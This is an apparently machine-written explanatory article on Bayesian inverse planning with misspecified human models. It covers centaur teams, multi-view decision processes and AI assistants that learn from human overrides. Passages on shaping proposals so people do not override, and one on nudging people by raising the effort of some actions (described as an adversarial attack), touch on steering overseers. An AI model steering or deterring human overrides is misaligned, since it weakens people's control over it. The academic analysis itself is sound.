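# Bayesian inverse planning with a misspecified human model: what is lost when an AI assumes the wrong model of human decisions

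## Why an AI that helps people needs a model of how they decide

Bayesian inverse planning is a method for inferring what a person wants, believes or finds hard from what the person does. It starts with a human model, which gives the probability of each action a person might take in each situation. It then applies Bayes' rule to find which goals and decision-making habits would have made the observed actions likely. An AI assistant can use the result to choose how to help and to predict how the person will respond. But people forget, misjudge odds and give in to temptation, and a human model that leaves out these tendencies can lead the assistant to wrong conclusions about them.

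*Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car whose passenger wants help eating healthily. The passenger prefers vegan food to doughnuts and asks for the nearest vegan restaurant, but the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. The passenger expects to resist, but near the shop takes the wheel, stops for a doughnut and regrets it. The car could instead turn off earlier and avoid the shop, which would add two time steps. The passenger could override this detour too, but saving two steps may not be worth the effort of taking over.

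A car that knows only the destination will propose the shortest route and end up at the doughnut shop. To find the detour, it must predict what the passenger will do at each point along each route, because the passenger can override its proposals. The general point has some experimental support. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing an inventory, *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) found that an assistant that inferred its user's biases and allowed for them did better than one that did not.

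### States, values and discounting

Researchers usually write such problems as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of states (the facts about the present situation that affect what happens next), actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and rewards, which can be negative. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, illustrate this with golf. The state is the hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball, and an action is a choice of club and shot. The probabilities reflect how uncertain a difficult shot is, and every shot has a reward of −1. In the car example, the state is a position on the map, an action is a move to a neighbouring position, and the reward is the value of the meal minus the time spent driving.

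A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The usual way to score a policy is to add up the rewards it brings, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward by the same proportion for every step of delay. In the notation of Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted so that rewards can depend on actions as well as states, two quantities follow:

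V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … , starting in state s and following the policy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (average of V over the states that may follow a)

V is the value of a state under the policy. Q, the action-value, is the average reward the person gets from taking action a now and following the policy afterwards. A policy is optimal if in every state it picks an action with the highest Q.

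The car and the passenger discount future rewards differently. Çelikok and colleagues give the car the standard exponential discount, with a factor of 0.95 per step, and the passenger a hyperbolic one, under which a reward t steps away is worth 1/(1 + kt) of its full value. Suppose, for illustration, that a doughnut is worth 6, a vegan meal that comes three steps later is worth 10, and k = 1. Ten steps before the shop, the passenger values the doughnut at 6/11, or 0.55, and the meal at 10/14, or 0.71, and so plans to drive on. At the shop door, the passenger values the doughnut at its full 6 and the meal at only 10/4, or 2.5. The preference has reversed although the full value of each food is the same. Under the exponential discount, the meal is worth about 1.43 times the doughnut at any distance, so a car that assumed its passenger discounted in the same way would never predict the stop.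 The passenger's subjective task model is the decision problem as the passenger sees it, with the passenger's own discounting or mistaken probabilities.

### From goals to actions and back

Given what someone wants and how they decide, forward planning predicts the actions they are likely to take. Inverse planning works backwards from actions to the goal. Baker and colleagues compare it to vision, which has to recover a scene from an image, the reverse of computer graphics. They describe a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs back. She may be moving erratically towards a fixed destination, may have changed her mind, or may have finished an errand on the way to somewhere else. Her movements fit all three explanations, so an observer has to combine how probable each one was beforehand with how well it predicts what she did.

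Bayes' rule does this weighing. Write g for the goal and θ for the planning parameters, the adjustable numbers in a human model such as a discount rate or a rate of forgetting. After the person has taken actions a₁ to a_T in states s₁ to s_T,

P(g, θ | actions, states) ∝ P(g, θ) × P(a₁ | s₁, g, θ) × … × P(a_T | s_T, g, θ)

The first factor on the right is the prior, the AI's probabilities before it has seen anything. The other factors come from the human model, so behaviour can change the AI's probabilities only through that model. Multiplying them together assumes that the person follows one policy throughout. Ramachandran and Amir state this assumption explicitly, and a person who is still learning would violate it.

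An AI can infer more than a person's goals. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) infer a person's planning process along with the goal, so even a failed plan is evidence of what the person wanted. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) infer goals together with beliefs about where things are. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) infer how fast a user forgets and what is currently in the user's memory.

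All this needs a formula for the probability of an action. The commonest choice is Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s, g, β) = exp(β Q(s, a; g)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; g)), with the sum running over all available actions a′

The parameter β expresses how reliably the person picks the best action. A β near zero makes every action equally likely, while a very large β leaves only the optimal actions, all equally likely (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*). Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify the Boltzmann formula as the distribution that assumes nothing about a person except how far their choices fall short of the best on average. A larger shortfall means a smaller β.

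Suppose a left turn leads to the vegan restaurant and a right turn to the doughnut shop, and the turn that suits the passenger's goal has an action-value 1 higher than the other. The passenger makes the better turn with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β)), which is 62% for β = 0.5 and 99.3% for β = 5. If the AI starts out thinking the two goals equally likely and sees one left turn, its belief in the vegan goal rises to 62% if it assumes β = 0.5 and to 99.3% if it assumes β = 5.

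Suppose the passenger faces the junction on three days and turns left, left and right. An AI with β fixed at 5 treats the right turn as cancelling one of the left turns, and stays 99.3% sure of the vegan goal. Another AI sees the same turns but starts with β = 0.5 and β = 5 equally likely, and infers the goal and β together. It ends up only 63% sure of the vegan goal and 97% sure that β is 0.5, because a passenger with β = 5 would almost never produce this mix of turns.

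### When the true model is missing

A set of candidate human models is misspecified if it does not contain the true one. If the passenger acts with β = 0.5, an AI that considers only β = 5 has a misspecified set, which adding β = 0.5 would repair. The doughnut problem is harder to repair, because someone who plans well everywhere else but stops at the shop every time is not making random errors, so no value of β describes them. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which uses the Boltzmann model, notes that the model can account for unsystematic deviations from optimality but not for other forms of approximate rationality.

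An AI that helps people can be in one of three situations. It may know the correct model of how the person decides and only have to plan its help. It may be uncertain among several candidate models that include the true one. Zhu and colleagues study this situation, since they assume that the AI knows the general form of the user's forgetting but not its rate. Or all of the AI's candidate models may be false. The distinction matters because results from the first two situations do not carry over to the third without further argument.

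Maze experiments by Baker and colleagues illustrate what can happen to an inference when the model leaves out a possibility. Sixteen people watched 99 short animations of a dot moving among three marked goals and rated which goal it was heading for. Their ratings correlated at 0.82 with an inverse planning model in which the dot pursues one fixed goal, and at 0.97 with a model in which the goal can change along the way. When a second group saw whole paths and judged what the goal had been earlier on, the correlations were 0.57 for the fixed-goal model and 0.95 for the changing-goal model. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model did best with β at 0.5 and the changing-goal model with β at 2. The fixed-goal model could explain detours only as noise, so it needed a lower β, which means noisier choices. This illustrates how an error elsewhere in a model can distort the fitted value of a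 planning parameter. Because the experiments compared the models with observers' judgments, they don't measure how far a narrow set of models would mislead a helper about a person's true goal.

A shortage of data can also look like misspecification. Zhu and colleagues simulated a user who had a 40% chance of forgetting a remembered observation at each step. Partway through the run, their method's estimate was still split between rates of 0.4 and 0.6, which lead to similar behaviour, but within 100 steps it settled on 0.4.

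The other problem is that several models may fit equally well. Ramachandran and Amir describe a decision problem with four states in which at least three quite different reward functions would explain the same policy. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have a person and a robot build one of two block shapes. Putting down the same first block is the right opening for both shapes, so the robot learns nothing from it, however rational it assumes the person to be. Seeing that opening again would not help, though a later move might. In these cases the truth is still among the candidates and the AI has reason to remain unsure, whereas an AI with a misspecified model can collect plenty of data and become very sure of a wrong answer.

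### Whose return

The measure of harm is the human's return, which is the total reward the person receives in the real environment minus a cost c for each override. An override happens when the person replaces the AI's proposed action with a different one.

human's return = (sum of rewards actually received) − c × (number of overrides)

The word "actually" excludes the reward the person expected under a mistaken view of the task, but it does not settle which preferences count when a person's preferences change over time. Çelikok and colleagues score the car journey by the undiscounted sum of rewards, which favours the passenger's preferences when planning the trip over their preferences at the shop door. This is a choice, though it seems right for someone who asked for help with eating healthily.

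The AI's own reward often differs from the human's. Zhu and colleagues reward their assistant when the user reaches the goal, and subtract a little for a reminder and more for telling the user what to do. In Çelikok and colleagues' set-up, the machine receives a separate penalty when the human overrides it, and their graphs plot the machine's return. In one experiment that penalty was 0.2, while the human's was only 0.05. A run that earned 10 units of reward before penalties, with ten overrides, would therefore score 8 for the machine and 9.5 for the human. A graph of the machine's return exaggerates how much a clumsy assistant reduces the human's reward, and would understate it if the penalties were reversed.

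### Origins

Inverse planning has roots in both machine learning and psychology. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied how to recover a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. Their *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Psychologists wanted to know how people read one another's intentions, and Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, answered by inverting a model of rational action. Two years later, Ramachandran and Amir applied Bayes' rule to Ng and Russell's problem. They inferred a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single best one, and allowed the expert to make mistakes. More recently, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, infer the intent behind one to three demonstrations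 and have a robot arm carry it out with new objects in new layouts.

In most of this work the AI watches first and acts later. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead puts the human and the AI in one game, now usually called an assistance game. Both act and both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. Fern and colleagues had earlier studied a helper that didn't know the human's goal, but they treated the human as part of the environment. Early examples of assistance games had around ten possible reward functions or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about 10⁴⁰⁰.

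Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also showed that a person may have good reason not to behave as the robot's human model predicts. In their example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Say the human puts a weight of 0.52 on each paperclip and 0.48 on each staple. The robot starts with all weights equally likely and assumes that the human acts as if no robot were there. If the human does act that way and makes two paperclips, the robot estimates the paperclip weight at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to the human. If the human instead makes one of each, giving up 0.04 on those two items, the robot concludes that the weight is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

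In the second case, the robot's model of the human was wrong and its estimate of the weight was slightly off, but it still took the best available action and the human was better off. An error in the assumed model affects a person through the AI's inference, its action and the resulting return, and the error's effect can shrink or grow at any of these steps.

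## When the AI knows the human's mistaken model

A person who misjudges the odds can undo an AI's good help by overruling it. The motivating example in *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) is a driver who gives too much weight to rare events and takes over from a self-driving car that was driving well. The paper analyses a version of this problem that favours the AI, which has a correct model of the world and knows exactly how the human's model is wrong. The AI and the human act in the same environment and receive the same reward, and they disagree only about transition probabilities, meaning how likely each next state is after each pair of actions. The AI's model is μ₁ and the human's subjective task model is μ₂.

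The AI commits to a policy at the start. The human observes that policy and plays a best response to it, meaning one that would earn the most reward if μ₂ were true. Game theorists call this leader-and-follower setup a Stackelberg game. Dimitrakakis and colleagues accept that a real person may not plan like this, and present the best response as the endpoint of a process in which the person adapts to the AI. In Çelikok and colleagues' protocol, the human instead sees each action the AI proposes and then responds to it.

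Dimitrakakis and colleagues define a c-intervention game for their simulations. The human has one null action, which leaves the AI's action in place. Every other human action replaces the AI's action and reduces the shared reward by c, because without this penalty the human might as well choose every action. Any MDP becomes such a game if the human has all of the AI's actions plus the null one.

In an invented example with three lanes, an accident has a penalty of 100, an override has a penalty of 2, and the driver believes every accident risk is ten times its true value.

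| Lane | True accident risk | Cost of lost time | True return | Return the driver expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1% | 0 | −1 | −10 |
| Middle | 0.4% | 1 | −1.4 | −5 |
| Slow | 0.1% | 3 | −3.1 | −4 |

If the car heads for the fast lane, the driver expects a return of −10 from leaving it alone and −6 from moving to the slow lane, including the override. The driver therefore takes over, and the true return is −5.1. If the car heads for the middle lane, the driver expects −5 from leaving it alone, which is better than −6, so the driver doesn't intervene and the true return is −1.4.

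### What the knowledge is worth

Dimitrakakis and colleagues compare three values, all calculated under the correct model:

joint optimum ≥ best policy for an AI that knows μ₂ ≥ policy of an AI that assumes μ₂ = μ₁

In the example these are −1, −1.4 and −5.1, if the car must pick a single lane rather than choose between lanes at random. The joint optimum requires choosing both agents' actions, which the AI cannot do. An AI that knows μ₂ picks the best of all its policies given how the human will actually respond. The policy that assumes agreement is one of those policies, so it cannot do better than the one the AI picks.

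In a c-intervention game, an AI that knows μ₂ can also always match what the human would achieve alone, by proposing exactly what the human would have done. The human then has no reason to override it. An AI that wrongly assumes agreement can leave the human worse off than acting alone. The driver alone would take the slow lane and get −3.1, which is 2 better than the result with the naive car.

### How loose the loss bound is

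The ordering leaves open how large the gaps are. For rewards between 0 and 1, Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that an AI that wrongly assumes agreement falls short of the joint optimum by at most

2γ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ / (1 − γ)²

For each state and pair of actions, we can sum the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities for each next state. The norm ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ is the largest of these sums. If the true chance of an accident is 1% and the human thinks it is 2%, the models differ by 0.01 on the accident and 0.01 on its absence, so the sum is 0.02.

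The denominator is squared because one misjudged step can lose up to 1/(1 − γ) in future value, and the same misjudgment can recur at every later step, which contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ). The error can also count twice, because the human may both underrate the good joint plan and overrate the alternative.

With γ = 0.95, the discount factor in the simulations, no policy can earn more than 20 in total, and the bound is 760 times the norm. An error of one percentage point about a single event therefore allows a loss of 15.2, about three-quarters of the maximum return. Once the error passes about 1.3 percentage points, the bound exceeds 20 and rules nothing out. A driver who multiplies a 0.1% accident risk by 25 is off by 2.4 points, for which the bound is about 36. (In the proceedings version, Dimitrakakis and colleagues leave γ out of the numerator, which raises the multiplier from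 760 to 800.)

The bound also doesn't depend on whether the disagreement changes what the human does. To account for this, Dimitrakakis and colleagues define an agent's influence in a state as the most it can shift the next-state probabilities by switching from one action to another. The AI has a real influence, calculated with μ₁, and a perceived influence, calculated with μ₂. They then measure the distance between two policies by taking the difference between their action probabilities in each state, multiplying it by the agent's influence there, and using the largest product.

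Changing one agent's policy by a distance D changes the return by at most Dγ/(1 − γ)². The loss from assuming agreement is therefore at most γ/(1 − γ)² times the distance between the human's actual response and the response the AI planned for. If the two responses are the same, nothing is lost, however wrong μ₂ is. But the multiplier is 380 at γ = 0.95, so the refined bound is seldom numerically useful when the responses differ.

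### When knowing the human's model must help

Dimitrakakis and colleagues also give a condition under which an AI is sure to gain by knowing μ₂. If the human's response to the naive policy were fixed, the AI could gain some amount Δ by switching to its own best response to it. But the human will see the new policy too, and may respond differently.

The AI can instead move part of the way, by playing a random mixture of the old policy and the new one, and stop before the human changes course. How far it can go depends on δ, the margin by which the human prefers the current response to the next best one. It also depends on how much difference the human thinks the AI's shift makes. The gain is at least

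Δ − γD₁/(1 − γ)² + (δ/2) × (D₁/D₂)

where D₁ is the distance between the AI's old and new policies measured by its real influence, and D₂ is the same distance measured by its perceived influence.

The bound on policy changes implies that Δ is at most γD₁/(1 − γ)². The first two terms therefore sum to at most zero, and any guaranteed gain must come from the last one. That term is large when the human strongly prefers the current response and underestimates the effect of the AI's actions. With γ = 0.95, Δ = 3, D₁ = 0.04 and δ = 1, the formula guarantees a gain only if the human perceives less than about one twenty-fourth of the AI's real effect. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an AI may gain a good deal without meeting it, as the car in the three-lane example does.

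In the extreme case, the human thinks that the AI has no influence at all, and so behaves the same way whatever the AI does. Duroselle (2017) gives an example in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Helper-AI Design*, an internship report supervised by Dimitrakakis. There are two states, one with a reward of 1 at each step and the other with no reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. An AI that expects the human to use the correct model gets 0 if it starts in the state without reward and 1 if it starts in the state with reward. An AI that knows the human's model gets 1.3 and 2.9 respectively. It can adapt freely to the human's behaviour because its own actions will not change that behaviour.

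In the reviews that NIPS published for *Multi-View Decision Processes* (2017), one reviewer had no intuition for how tight these bounds were, and another could not tell whether they were non-trivial. The figures above support the reviewers on the bounds' size. The more useful result is the qualitative one that a false belief does harm only through the actions it changes.

### Planning backwards from the last step

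Dimitrakakis and colleagues use backward induction to find a policy for the AI. The algorithm works from the final step back to the first, so at every step it has already computed the value of each possible next state to each agent. It gives every pair of actions two values, one for the AI under μ₁ and one for the human under μ₂.

Then, for each human action, the algorithm solves a linear program, an optimization problem whose goal and constraints are weighted sums. The solution is the set of probabilities over the AI's actions that gives the highest true value while ensuring that the human likes the chosen human action at least as well as any other. Some of these programs have no solution, because no behaviour by the AI would make the human prefer that action. The algorithm keeps the best solution it finds, records the resulting values and moves back one step.

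In the three-lane example the driver has four actions, which are to leave the car alone or to override it into one of the lanes. Overriding into the fast or middle lane can never be the driver's favourite, since overriding into the slow lane costs the same and looks better. Those two programs have no solution. The program for overriding into the slow lane gives −5.1. For leaving the car alone, the car has to keep the driver's expected return at −6 or above. The best way to do that is to choose the fast lane with probability 0.2 and the middle lane with probability 0.8, which gives a true return of −1.32. (A slightly smaller share of fast driving would break the driver's tie.)

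Randomising therefore returns slightly more than always choosing the middle lane, which returns −1.4. This works only because the driver responds to the policy without seeing which lane the car has picked. Under the protocol of Çelikok and colleagues, the driver would override the fast lane whenever the car proposed it, and the same mixture would return −2.14.

### Why the best policy is hard to find

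Finding the AI's best commitment is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every problem of this kind. Letchford and colleagues showed in 2012 that finding the best policy to commit to in stochastic games is NP-hard. Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that the AI's problem is at least as hard by converting any two-player stochastic game, including one between opponents, into a multi-view problem with a shared reward. The conversion is possible because agents who want the same thing but disagree about where actions lead can rank those actions in opposite orders.

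The problem is hard partly because the human's choice now depends on what the AI has committed to do later. Suppose the best route follows a motorway and then crosses a bridge. A fast crossing is better, but the driver fears the bridge and will choose the motorway only if the car has committed to crossing slowly. The car should therefore cross slowly if the driver still has to choose the motorway, but fast if the journey starts at the foot of the bridge, with no other route.

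The best speed on the bridge therefore depends on how the car got there. An ordinary MDP always has a stationary policy (a fixed rule for choosing an action in each state) that is best from every starting state. Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that a multi-view problem may have no such policy, using a counterexample in which the optimal policy depends on the states visited earlier.

Backward induction works badly in such cases because it fixes how to cross the bridge before evaluating the motorway. It would choose the fast crossing, because that is better once the driver is at the bridge, but the driver would then take another route at the earlier junction. On an infinite horizon, it may also never converge to a single policy. Dimitrakakis and colleagues describe the algorithm as approximate, and a NIPS reviewer objected that it has no guarantee on how far its policies may be from optimal.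 It also requires a finite set of states and actions, which the same reviewer thought far removed from real driving.

### The highway and the shelter

To test the algorithm, Dimitrakakis and colleagues compared six conditions in two simulated c-intervention games, each lasting 100 steps. In the highway game, faster lanes carry a higher risk of accident, and the human overestimates that risk by a factor of up to 50. In the other game, the two agents search a 5 × 5 grid for food while maintaining a shelter that may collapse. The human overestimates the probabilities and thinks diagonal moves are more prone to error than they are.

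| Condition | What the agents assume and do |
|---|---|
| OPT | Both agents have the correct model |
| PURE | The AI knows the human's wrong model and never randomises |
| MIXED | The AI knows the human's wrong model and may randomise |
| STAT | The AI repeats one rule throughout, the best of those PURE used in its first 25 steps |
| NAIVE | The AI does not allow for the human's error |
| HUMAN | Both agents act on the human's wrong model, as if the human had full control at no override cost |

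PURE, MIXED and STAT did considerably better than NAIVE and HUMAN in both games. MIXED did slightly better than PURE and STAT, as in the three-lane example. PURE and STAT performed similarly, which suggests that backward induction usually converged to a stationary policy in these games, even though this is not guaranteed in theory.

At low override costs, NAIVE did worse than HUMAN. The AI in NAIVE knew the truth about the world but was wrong about the person, so the simulated human kept overriding it to carry out the same mistaken policy that HUMAN carries out with no override cost.

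NAIVE must be the naive policy in the paper's theory, in which the AI has the correct model and assumes that the human shares it. The paper's description, that the AI "assumes that the human's model is correct", could also mean that the AI adopts the human's wrong beliefs. But then the AI would propose what the human wanted, the human would have nothing to override, and NAIVE would do as well as HUMAN, whereas the paper attributes NAIVE's poor result to the cost of overrides. Duroselle's "uninformed" AI also fits the first reading, since it expects the human to play optimally under the real model.

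As override costs rose, every condition except HUMAN came closer to OPT, because the human took over less often. The three-lane example shows that this improvement need not be steady. The naive car's return is −3.1 − c for any override cost c below 6, so raising the cost within that range lowers the return. Above 6, the driver tolerates the fast lane and the return jumps to −1. This is good for the driver only because the car is right about the risks, since the same cost would also stop a driver from correcting a car that was wrong.

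The mathematics of steering also doesn't depend on good intentions. Saarland Informatics Campus' *Research Spotlight*, which covers later work in this line, describes how an AI could nudge people by making some actions take more effort, and classifies this steering as a form of adversarial attack on the human.

The simulations are better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size. In the highway game, one parameter sets the penalties for both overriding and driving slowly, so the results can't separate their effects. The simulated humans also planned perfectly within their mistaken models, and the AI knew those models exactly. The experiments therefore measure how much such knowledge would help, but leave open whether an AI could acquire it, for example by learning from overrides, as in the work of Çelikok and colleagues.

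### When an inaccurate belief is good enough

Dimitrakakis and Parkes had earlier reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with the NAIVE result. Their 2017 preprint with Jarboui and other colleagues, *Multi-view Sequential Games*, developed helper policies under different assumptions about what the AI knows. It reported from experiments that an AI can be a useful helper even if its beliefs about the human model are inaccurate.

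Both results can hold because the harm depends on which wrong belief the AI has. In the three-lane example, the override cost is 2 and the driver exaggerates risks tenfold. The car assumes the driver exaggerates by some other factor, and it chooses a single lane without randomising.

| Exaggeration the car assumes | Lane it proposes | What the driver does | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 times | Fast | Overrides into the slow lane | −5.1 |
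| Between 5 and 13.3 times | Middle | Accepts | −1.4 |
| More than 13.3 times | Slow | Accepts | −3.1 |

A car that assumes a factor of 6 or 13 is badly wrong about the driver but still makes the best single-lane choice. A car that assumes a factor of 50 loses some return but does no worse than the driver alone. The naive car assumes a factor of 1, which is in the harmful range. An AI can also be useful without being optimal. Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues only needed to find some inaccurate beliefs that left the AI helpful, whereas the NAIVE condition tests one particular belief.

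An AI should not always assume the worst of people's judgment. If the driver judged the risks correctly, a car that assumed a factor of 50 would propose the slow lane, and the driver would incur a penalty for overriding it and taking the fast lane. The return would be −3, compared with −1 for the driver alone.

Some inaccurate beliefs about the human's model do no harm, because they predict the same behaviour as the true model. Duroselle constructed transition models that were far apart but led a simulated human, who chose by the Boltzmann rule, to respond almost identically to 100 randomly generated AI policies. An AI that attributed the wrong one of two such models to the human would still predict the human's responses almost perfectly, and it needs the human's model only for those predictions when it plans.

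A policy tuned closely to one estimate of the human leaves less room for error. The mixture of fast and middle lanes makes the driver exactly indifferent between accepting and overriding it. If the driver's true factor were 10.5 instead of 10, the driver would override the mixture and the return would fall from −1.32 to −5.1. Always proposing the middle lane earns 0.08 less when the estimate is right, but the driver accepts it up to a factor of 13.3. The slight advantage of MIXED in the simulations may therefore depend on the AI knowing the human's model exactly.

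A wrong model also had uneven effects in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), in which a robot assists a person who is still learning which of several options gives the most reward. The researchers trained each robot to help one type of learner, then paired it with the other types. Assuming some form of learning, even the wrong one, generally worked better than assuming that the person already knew the best option and only occasionally slipped. A robot trained for learners who usually take the option that looks best, and otherwise pick at random, helped all the suboptimal learners. No other robot successfully helped those learners, though. The robot trained for an optimal learner made results worse for every type it was paired with.

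## Learning the human's model and effort cost from overrides

In simulations by Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, the AI knew the human's mistaken beliefs and the effort cost of an override from the start. Çelikok and colleagues drop both assumptions. Their AI starts with many candidate human models, each with its own effort cost, and narrows them down by making proposals and seeing which ones the human overrides.

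They call the human and the AI together a centaur, a team that acts as a single decision-maker. In *Artificial intelligence can offset human frailties, leading to better decisions*, Aalto University's news article about the research, Çelikok traces the term to chess in the late 1990s, when people began to compete in teams with computers. He says novices do best in such teams, because grandmasters think they know better than the computer and override it when they disagree.

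### Propose, then allow or override

At each step the AI proposes an action, and the human sees it and either allows it or overrides it at a cost c. Both then see which action takes effect. The AI learns of an override only after making its proposal, so it has to predict the human's response.

An override can also change the AI's own reward. In a self-driving car, it makes sense to penalise the AI for forcing the passenger to take the wheel. For an aircraft, Çelikok and colleagues suggest that the designer might instead reward the AI for safely provoking an override when the operator is losing attention. The designer chooses the size of this reward or penalty, but the AI has to infer the effort cost c, which reflects how much the human wants to leave the task to the AI.

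The protocol never removes any of the human's options, and the human can override every proposal. The AI can influence the human only by choosing what to propose. Earlier work in behavioural economics dealt with people's changing preferences by removing the tempting options, an approach that Çelikok and colleagues consider unsuitable for an AI.

The human and the AI each have a subjective model of the task. Dimitrakakis and colleagues allowed the two models to differ only in their transition probabilities, but here they can also differ in how they discount rewards. Either model can differ from the real task, so the AI can be wrong about the task as well as the human.

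### When an optimistic human takes over

Whether an override is worth the effort depends on what the AI will do afterwards. A human who thought this through would have to predict the AI's later proposals, which depend on the AI's predictions about the human, and so on without end. Çelikok and colleagues avoid this regress by assuming a "machine-optimistic" human, who expects the AI to do exactly what the human would do from the next step on.

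Write Q_h(s, a) for the value that the human's subjective task model gives to action a in state s, if the human's own best policy follows. Allowing the AI's proposal a is then worth Q_h(s, a). Overriding it with a′ is worth Q_h(s, a′) − c. The cost is the same for every replacement, so the human will always choose their own favourite action. They override exactly when

(highest Q_h(s, a′) over all actions a′) − Q_h(s, a) > c

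The left-hand side is the loss the human expects from letting the proposal through. If the AI knows these action-values and c, it can predict every response.

Optimism can lead the human to override too little or too much. Suppose the effort cost c of an override is 2, and the passenger allows a turn because they expect to lose only 1.5 from it. But the turn leads to a road where the car proposes two more such turns, which the passenger also allows, for a total subjective loss of 4.5. Overriding the first turn would have avoided this loss for an effort cost of 2. A passenger overrides too much when, for example, they override the car to leave a road they dislike, but the car steers back to it at the next junction, so the override helps much less than they expected.

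Çelikok and colleagues base the assumption on psychological research showing that optimism is a common shortcut in human decisions. They present it as one of many possible human models, and their experiments have no human participants.

The machine-optimistic rule makes the human's response depend on the situation, even though c stays fixed. The same person may reject a change of route at one junction and accept it at another, where they think less is at stake. An AI that accounts for this can look for junctions where the person will accept its help. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) gives a different kind of threshold, for a person and an autonomous system that hand control back and forth. It is the lowest inclination to intervene at which an override is cost-effective. In the simplest case, the threshold is H/(H + A) in every state, where H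 is the human's switching cost and A is the autonomous system's. If H is 1 and A is 3, an inclination of 0.25 is enough.

### Three routes and an unknown effort cost

An invented example shows how an AI can learn the effort cost c. A car can offer its passenger route A, B or C, which are truly worth 10, 8 and 4 to the passenger. The passenger mistakenly thinks that C is better than A by 3 and better than B by 1.5. An override replaces the car's route with C. The car knows all of this but not c, which it considers equally likely to be 1, 2 or 4. It tries to maximise the passenger's return.

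| Effort cost c | Return if the car offers A | Return if it offers B | Return if it offers C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (override) | 3 (override) | 4 |
| 2 | 2 (override) | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 6.33 | 4 |

Although A is the best route, a car that has only one trip to plan should offer B. Two of the three possible passengers would override A, which takes effort, and end up on C. Çelikok and colleagues cite experiments with people by Elmalech and colleagues, which similarly found that giving sometimes suboptimal advice could work better than always giving the best advice, because the best advice was too hard for people to follow.

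Suppose the car offers B and the passenger accepts. This rules out c = 1, because that passenger would have overridden B. It doesn't distinguish c = 2 from c = 4, and offering B again never will, since both passengers accept it. The only way to tell them apart is to offer A. The passenger with c = 2 then gets 2 and the one with c = 4 gets 10, an average of 6, while B would give 8 for certain. The test loses 2 on average on that trip, but the car has an even chance of learning that the passenger will accept A, which gives 2 more than B on every later trip. The expected gain is 1 per later trip, so the test is worthwhile only if more than two trips follow it.

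A car that plans several trips ahead should offer A first if it will make at least four trips, and B first if it will make three or fewer. Compared with offering B first and A second, offering A first identifies the passenger with c = 4 one trip sooner, which gains 2 points. It makes the passenger with c = 1 override once more, which loses 1 point, and makes no difference to the passenger with c = 2. The average gain is a third of a point over the whole series.

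### The human as a hidden part of the environment

To find such plans in general, the AI has to count what it will learn from an action as part of the action's value. Çelikok and colleagues do this by turning the AI's problem into a Bayes-adaptive partially observable Markov decision process.

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the AI can't see the whole state. It receives observations that depend on the state and keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible states. Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2018), in *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, describe the Bayes-adaptive version, in which the AI is also uncertain about the rules of the environment. The AI treats the unknown rules as another hidden part of the state, so it learns about them by updating its belief as usual. An optimal plan for this enlarged problem strikes the best balance between learning and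 collecting reward, given the AI's initial beliefs.

In a centaur, the unknown rule is the human's behaviour. Let θ stand for the human's subjective task model and effort cost together. The AI proposes a, the human responds with h, and e is the action that takes effect, which is a if the human allows it and the human's replacement if not. For the AI, the chance of reaching the next state s′ is

P(s′ | s, a, θ) = Σ P(h | s, a, θ) × P(s′ | s, e), with the sum running over the human's possible responses h

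The AI therefore treats the human as part of the process that determines where its proposals lead. It never sees θ directly, but updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule after each human response.

In the general method that Katt and colleagues describe, the AI would learn where proposals lead by counting how often each result followed each combination of state and action, then using the proportions as estimates. This requires no model of the human, but it is slow, because an override in one place changes only the counts for that place. On a grid of 25 squares with eight possible moves, the AI would have to learn about 200 pairs of square and proposal separately. In the method of Çelikok and colleagues, the AI instead keeps probabilities over θ. One override can then change its predictions everywhere, because the same beliefs, discounting and effort cost affect all the human's responses.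 This is faster, but it relies on the candidates for θ describing people correctly.

### Many task models, few behaviours

A probability of failure or a rate of discounting can take infinitely many values, and the AI would have to solve a separate decision problem for each one to know how the human would respond. Çelikok and colleagues avoid this by observing that many task models lead to the same behaviour. If there are finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many ways to respond to proposals, so the values of θ fall into finitely many behavioural classes. Within each class, every θ gives the same response to every proposal in every state.

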